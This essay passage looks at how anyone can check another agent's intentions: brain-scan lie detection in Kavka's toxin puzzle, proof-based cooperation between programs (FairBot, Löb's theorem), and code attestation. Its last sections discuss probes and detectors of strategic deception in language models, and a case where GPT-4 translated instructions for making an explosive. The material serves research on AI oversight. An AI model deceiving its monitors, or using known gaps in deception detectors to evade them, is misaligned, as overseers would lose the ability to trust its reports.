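Scanning everyone twice would probably help less than multiplying the odds suggests. If a pretender has one chance in 1,000 of passing each scan, she has one in a million of passing both only if the two results are independent. But whatever let her through the first time, such as an unusual brain or good training, is likely to help her again. If one in ten of the pretenders who passed the first scan also passed the second, the combined rate would be one in 10,000, and about 91 per cent of those who passed both would be sincere. Doctor X would do better to add a different kind of test, in which the same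 trick or peculiarity wouldn't help.

### How does the experimenter know who intends what?

All this assumes that the tester knows which of the three million people are pretending. A detector of intentions must learn from examples that someone has already labelled. Rathkopf, Heinrichs and Heinrichs (2022) explain in *Can we read minds by imaging brains?* that decoding experiments typically have a training phase, in which a program links patterns of brain activity to labels, and a testing phase, in which it applies what it has learned. They are willing to count the testing phase as mind reading even if the labels came from what subjects said. The result is only as trustworthy as the labels, which can come from the instructions subjects were given, what they say, or what they later do.

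In studies of lying, the experimenter usually tells some people to plan an act and others to claim falsely that they will do it. But an instruction doesn't guarantee an intention. A volunteer who expects to be interrupted may never settle on doing the task, and one who has agreed to pretend may come to intend it. The groups can also differ in something other than whether they intend to act. The liars in the study by Bogaard and colleagues intended to install a virus and covered this up with a story about something else. Someone who only pretends to intend to drink the toxin needn't be hiding any plan except not to drink it, so a detector that is good at spotting cover stories might miss the pretence.

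Relying on the subject's word means trusting what the detector is supposed to check. Honest people can also be wrong about their intentions. In the experiment described earlier, a sham interface led people to over-report intentions to move a line. In *Action fluency and conscious intention*, Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026) note that many studies ask people about an intention only after they have acted. The researchers instead interrupted people at unpredictable moments during a typing task, and found that people became aware of an intention more than a second before acting.

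Sometimes a person's report and a decoder disagree and nothing shows which is wrong. *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex coincide with the subjective onset of movement intention* (2025) compares when participants said their intention to move began with when a decoder's signal, read from electrodes in the brain, rose clearly above the noise. The two times agreed fairly well on average but differed on individual trials. On trials without any movement, the main burst of brain activity matched the reported time better than the decoder's. That is some reason to believe the report, but not proof, since the burst could reflect becoming aware of an intention that was already there.

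Later conduct is good evidence of an earlier intention when very little time passes between them. Haynes and colleagues inferred from each answer what the subject had intended a few seconds earlier, and few people would have had a reason to switch from adding to subtracting in that time. Over a whole morning people can change their minds, so if Doctor X labelled every contestant who didn't drink as a pretender, he would be training his scanner to predict who drinks rather than to detect who intended to.

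Mistakes in the labels limit what any test can show. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the three million supposed pretenders has accidentally formed a real intention. A flawless scanner would pass those 300 people, and the tester would record 300 false alarms. He could not tell this scanner from one that really does make a mistake once in 10,000. To show that a scanner errs only once in a million, he needs even more reliable labels. He has no instrument to produce them, because it would already have to do what he is trying to show the scanner can do.

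The stakes would also be higher than in the laboratory. A pretender with a million dollars to gain has a motive to practise and to hire people who understand the machine. She and an honest contestant may be equally frightened, so both could differ from the relaxed students on whom the program was trained. Tests on real fraudsters would have realistic stakes, but researchers can't rely on fraudsters to say which of their promises were false. Tuning the scanner to each contestant, as the mixed-reality researchers did with their participants, would require her to supply examples of her own real and pretended intentions, and a pretender could supply bad ones.

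### Machines that only seem to read minds

A detector can also change what people say merely because they believe it works. In 1971, the psychologists Edward Jones and Harold Sigall described a method called the *bogus pipeline*. The experimenter attaches electrodes to a person and persuades her that the machine reads her true attitudes, for example by having it "discover" answers that she gave earlier and thinks he hasn't seen. He then asks her to guess what the machine will show. In an early study by Sigall and Richard Page, white American students described Black Americans less favourably when they thought the machine was checking them than when they filled in an ordinary questionnaire.

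The students may have been reporting what they feared the machine would find rather than the truth. A 1978 study by Barbara Quigley-Fernandez and James Tedeschi is more convincing because the experimenters knew the right answer. An accomplice gave students inside information about a test they were going to take, and students who believed the machine worked were more willing to admit having received it. Neal Roese and David Jamieson reviewed 31 published studies in 1993 and found that, on the whole, people give less flattering answers under the bogus pipeline.

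People are easily persuaded that a machine can read their minds. Sabrina Ali, Michael Lifshitz and Amir Raz showed in 2014 that they could pass off an old salon hair dryer as a mind-reading brain scanner. They used a magic trick to make it appear to identify what students were thinking of, and most of the students found it credible.

Believing in a machine may also change the mental state it is supposed to read. Jay Olson and colleagues (2016) put 60 people in a mock scanner and asked them to choose numbers. When participants thought the scanner was influencing their choices, they felt less in control and took longer to decide than when they thought it was only reading them. A contestant who believed the billionaire's machine could give her an intention might sincerely report one at midnight without having decided anything.

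Such faith would help the billionaire mainly by keeping pretenders away. If 99 per cent of the pretenders among the million claimants believed in the scanner and stayed at home, 9,990 pretenders would remain, and about ten of them would pass, along with 999 sincere people. A pass would then be right about 99 per cent of the time, with the same scanner. But the pretenders who still turn up are those who doubt the scanner or have trained against it, and they may pass much more often than one time in 1,000. If one in ten of them passed, pretenders would again make up half of those who passed. The others might also lose their faith in the scanner once a winner let slip that she had never meant to drink.

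## Programs that read each other's code

Doctor X had to infer an intention from signals in a brain and had no reliable way to check his inferences. Two computer programs can do better because each can read the other's source code, which determines how that other program will act. If an observer can ever be certain of an agent's commitments, it is most likely in this case.

Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) describes a prisoner's dilemma played once, in which each of two people submits a program to play for them. For example, each might be deciding whether to open some private disk space to the public. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. One computer runs both programs. As John von Neumann explained in the 1940s, a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read, so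 each program can read the other before choosing a move.

Tennenholtz's program compares the two files. It cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. If both players hand it in, the files match and each player gets 2. A player who hands in anything else faces a program that defects, and so gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a *program equilibrium*. The players can cooperate this way without courts, reputations or a second round. He shows that the same method works in other games, with any number of players, and can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as they could still get if all the others set out to punish them.

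### Why exact copies are fragile

Adding a comment to a program doesn't change what it does, but if one player adds one, the files no longer match and both programs defect, as Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. The same happens if one player writes the program in C++ and the other in Python. The exact-match test has a false-alarm rate of zero in detecting cooperators, because a true copy is certain to cooperate. But its hit rate is also close to zero unless the players have agreed on a text beforehand.

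A player could add a list of other approved programs, but somebody would have to check each of them first. Alternatively, a player's program could run the opponent's program and see what it does. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study programs of this kind in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Their advantage is that they respond in the same way to any two programs that behave alike. But if both players use such programs, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on for ever.

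Randomness can end the loop. Suppose each program cooperates immediately one time in 100, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. The chain then ends after about 100 runs on average, and two such programs always cooperate. But a program that always defects will exploit each of them one time in 100.

### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Its proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programmers can encode a program's text as a number and its running as a calculation, which turns claims about programs into claims about arithmetic. The opponent's text doesn't have to resemble FairBot's, because FairBot's choice depends only on what it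 can prove about the opponent.

FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. A formal system is *sound* if everything it proves is true, so if FairBot's system is sound, no opponent can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates. For example, DefectBot always defects, so a sound system contains no proof that it cooperates. FairBot therefore defects against it, and FairBot's owner gets 1 instead of 0.

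It is harder to see what happens when two FairBots meet. Each seems to be waiting for a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither is instructed to go first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen. All of them either predicted that both programs would defect or gave a bad argument for cooperation, such as that it would be better for both.

In fact they cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that if a formal system can prove, of some particular statement, "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", then it can also prove the statement itself. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If arithmetic could prove the harmless-sounding sentence "if arithmetic proves the Riemann hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true", it could also prove the hypothesis,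 even if the hypothesis were false.

Take two FairBots, which may be written in different programming languages. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. By the first program's code, if B has a proof, then A is true. By the second's, if A has a proof, then B is true. The formal system can prove both of these facts from the code.
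2. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can easily get a proof of A and a proof of B from it.
3. So the system can prove that if "A and B" has a proof, then "A and B" is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove "A and B".
5. The first program's search finds a proof of B, the second's finds a proof of A, and both cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev. The fourth step uses Löb's theorem, and the argument behind that theorem is short. Let P be the statement "A and B", and let S be the self-referential sentence "if S has a proof, then P is true". Suppose that S has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S has one. Together with S, this gives a proof of P, and by step 3, P is then true. So the system has proved that if S has a proof, P is true. This statement is S itself, so S now has a proof, and P follows.

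*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives a similar derivation, but assumes that the system is sound before concluding that both programs cooperate. This assumption is unnecessary for two FairBots, because each cooperates once it finds the proof. Soundness matters with other opponents, since an unsound system might contain a proof that DefectBot cooperates.

It also matters which way the burden of proof runs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares a program like FairBot with one that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Replacing "cooperates" with "defects" in the five steps shows that two copies of the second program will defect against each other if they search for long enough, even though it sounds more trusting than the first.

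### No false alarms, but some misses

The three rules make different kinds of mistake:

| Rule | Defectors it accepts | Cooperators it misses | Against its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate only with an exact copy | None | All those with a different text | Cooperates |
| Cooperate only with a proof of cooperation | None, if the axioms are sound | Those whose cooperation it can't prove | Cooperates |
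| Cooperate unless there is a proof of defection | Those whose defection it can't prove | None, if the axioms are sound | Defects |

The last two rows assume a long enough search. In an example from Critch and colleagues, the third program can search only proofs of up to ten characters. It cooperates with DefectBot because even the simplest proof that DefectBot defects is longer. With a limit of a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, it would find the proof and defect.

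FairBot's proofs are better evidence than anything Doctor X could offer, but they still depend on trusting the axioms. Peano arithmetic can't prove that FairBot will defect against DefectBot. That would require proving that there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. An observer who wants to prove that FairBot will defect must therefore add consistency as an assumption. Few mathematicians doubt it, so this is a very small gap in the evidence.

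Barasz and colleagues use the stronger system to design PrudentBot, which cooperates only if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent will cooperate with it and the stronger system proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but it defects against CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone. The second condition tests whether the opponent's cooperation depends on how others act, and so whether a commitment is conditional. Barasz and colleagues defend taking advantage of CooperateBot by comparing it to a cold virus, which nobody feels obliged to repay for not mutating into something worse.

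A sound proof can also establish the wrong fact. JustBot, another of their programs, cooperates with any opponent that it can prove will cooperate with FairBot. Someone can exploit it by writing a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text and defects against all others. JustBot's proof would be correct, but it would only show how the program treats FairBot, just as proof that a borrower always repays his bank doesn't show that he will repay another lender.

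### Why no checker can decide every case

FairBot misses some cooperators, and no checker can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will cooperate with a given opponent. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem rules out a perfect checker for any property of what a program does, provided some programs have the property and others lack it. It doesn't cover properties of how a program's text looks, and some of those are easy to check, such as whether the text is longer than 100 lines.

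To see why, imagine a perfect checker. Someone could write a program that contains a copy of the checker, runs it on the program's own text, and then does the opposite of what the checker reports, defecting if the report is "cooperate" and cooperating if it is "defect." (A standard technique lets a program reproduce its own text.) The checker is wrong either way, so it wasn't perfect. None of the program's code is hidden, and anyone who reads its few lines can see exactly how it uses the checker's report.

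A checker can avoid this contradiction if it sometimes gives no verdict. Suppose FairBot searches for proofs up to some maximum length. A contrary program runs the same search, defects if the search finds a proof that it will cooperate, and cooperates if the search finds nothing. Any such proof would have a false conclusion, so if the axioms are sound, the search finds nothing. However large the maximum is, FairBot can't recognise that the contrary program will cooperate, so FairBot defects and the contrary program gets 0.

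The program consults FairBot's search and not our reasoning, which is why we could work out that it will cooperate. Similarly, a stubborn person could prove wrong anyone who told her in advance what she would do, but an observer who kept the prediction private might get it right. Kavka's billionaire doesn't have this problem, because his scanner doesn't predict what the contestant will do.

A time limit makes the question decidable. Suppose every program has to answer within a million steps, and failing to answer counts as defecting. A checker can then run any program for a million steps and see what happens. The contrary program no longer defeats the checker, because running the checker would use up its million steps and it would count as a defector. One drawback is that a slow cooperator counts as a defector too. Another is that the checker needs more time than the programs it checks, so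 two programs with the same limit can't check each other this way. Tennenholtz avoids the problem by allowing only programs without loops, which always finish.

Proofs can avoid the second problem, because a short proof may settle what a long calculation will produce. The original FairBot could search for a proof for ever, so it might never give an answer. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two FairBots cooperate if their limits are large enough, even if the limits differ. Their designs can differ too, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a proof, within its limit, that the other will cooperate. If its limit is too small, FairBot fails to recognise even CooperateBot as a cooperator. But the limit never makes it accept a defector, so it lowers the hit rate and leaves the false-alarm rate at zero.

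The search may still be too slow to be practical. For simplicity, Critch and colleagues have their programs try every string of characters in alphabetical order. With 64 symbols, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ strings of just 50 characters, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Real proof-finding software takes shortcuts, but nobody can guarantee that a shortcut will find a given proof in time.

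### No afternoon in which to change its mind

Critch imagines two FairBots running in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same moment. The first finds its proof before the second prints anything, so nothing the second prints can affect the first. It may seem that the second program's owner would do better if it printed "defect" and won 3. The toxin contestant is in a similar position in the afternoon, once the money has arrived.

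But the first program has proved what the second will print. If the second program were going to print "defect" at that point, its code would be different, and the first program would have found no proof and defected too. Unlike Doctor X's scan, the proof covers the act itself, so the second program can't do something else later.

The owner is more like the contestant tied to Gauthier's couch. The owner chooses when handing in the program and has no choice afterwards. Kavka and Gauthier could therefore both recommend handing in FairBot and still disagree about whether a person who is free to pour the toxin away should drink it.

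### The code shown and the code that runs

All this assumes that each player sees the program that will run. Barasz and colleagues call their setting artificial, mainly because it includes a "perfectly reliable exchange of source code". Tennenholtz meets this assumption by having the same computer compare the files and run them. But he notes that the computer may not have the authority to carry out what the programs choose. For example, a program could choose to open its owner's disk space, but the owner could keep it closed.

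The problem is worse without a shared computer. Suppose a company borrows money in January, and a program will decide in June whether to repay it. The company sends the lender a file, and the lender proves that the program in it will repay. But the company may be running a different program. It could install a security chip that measures the software on its machine and signs a report of the measurements, but the lender would then have to trust the chip and its maker.

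Even genuine source code may not be enough, because computers usually run a translation of it produced by another program, a compiler. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that someone could rig a compiler to insert a back door into the programs it translates. The back door needn't appear in the source code of those programs, or even in the compiler's own.

The company could also show the right program in January and replace it in May. A proof can account for changes a program makes to itself by rules in its own text, but not for what an owner with access to the machine might do. The company could give up that access by handing the program to a third party, or by putting it on a blockchain, where many computers run the same public code. The lender would then have to check that the third party was honest, or that the blockchain program didn't let an owner update it.

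Suppose the lender is 98 per cent sure that the file is the program the company is running and, if it is, 97 per cent sure that nobody will replace it before June. The proof then supports a confidence of only

0.98 × 0.97 = 0.95

that the company will repay, unless the lender has other reasons to expect it. A more rigorous proof wouldn't raise this figure. If the company's director can replace the program, the lender also has to judge whether the director intends to leave it alone, and no proof about the program can settle that.

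### Trained neural networks

*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) discusses a type of artificial agent, partly inspired by Bratman, whose designers write its beliefs, desires and intentions into the code. An investigator can read the intentions there. A neural network consists largely of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. An investigator can read every weight, but none is labelled as a commitment. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore look at how an agent behaves. Suppose a self-driving car could have made a collision anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent likely, and its driving made one 80 per cent likely. That is seven-eighths of the way from the lowest figure to the highest, which they would count as fairly strong evidence that the car was acting towards a collision. If the car could hardly have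 affected the outcome, they would draw no conclusion.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention formally in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an act if some other act would serve the agent just as well, provided that the other act were also guaranteed to cause the outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and if they were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't bother. To test for an intention, researchers can guarantee the outcome and see whether the behaviour changes. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended aspirin, which Ward and colleagues take as evidence that it had intended to get him to seek help. GPT-4 also translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when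 the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, but the extra sentence may have changed how it classified the request, or which of its aims took priority. The definition covers only the intention with which an agent acts, which Ward and colleagues distinguish from an intention for the future, such as the contestant's intention to drink the toxin tomorrow.

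Researchers can also look inside a network with a *probe*, a program that learns to classify patterns in the network's internal activity. But Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody has the examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception, because researchers can't confidently label a model's statements as deceptive or honest. Doctor X had the same trouble with his pretenders, and it is worse with language models because their apparent beliefs change so easily with the context. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, it kept to that identity under most questioning. They concluded that the instruction had probably changed Gemini's beliefs, meaning the beliefs that best predict its behaviour, rather than made it lie. They also point out that a model could in principle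 be a giant table of stored answers, like Block's conversation machine, in which case a probe would find no pattern that marked the deceptive ones. They accept that a detector trained on simple deception might also work on strategic deception, but nobody could show that it did without labelled examples.
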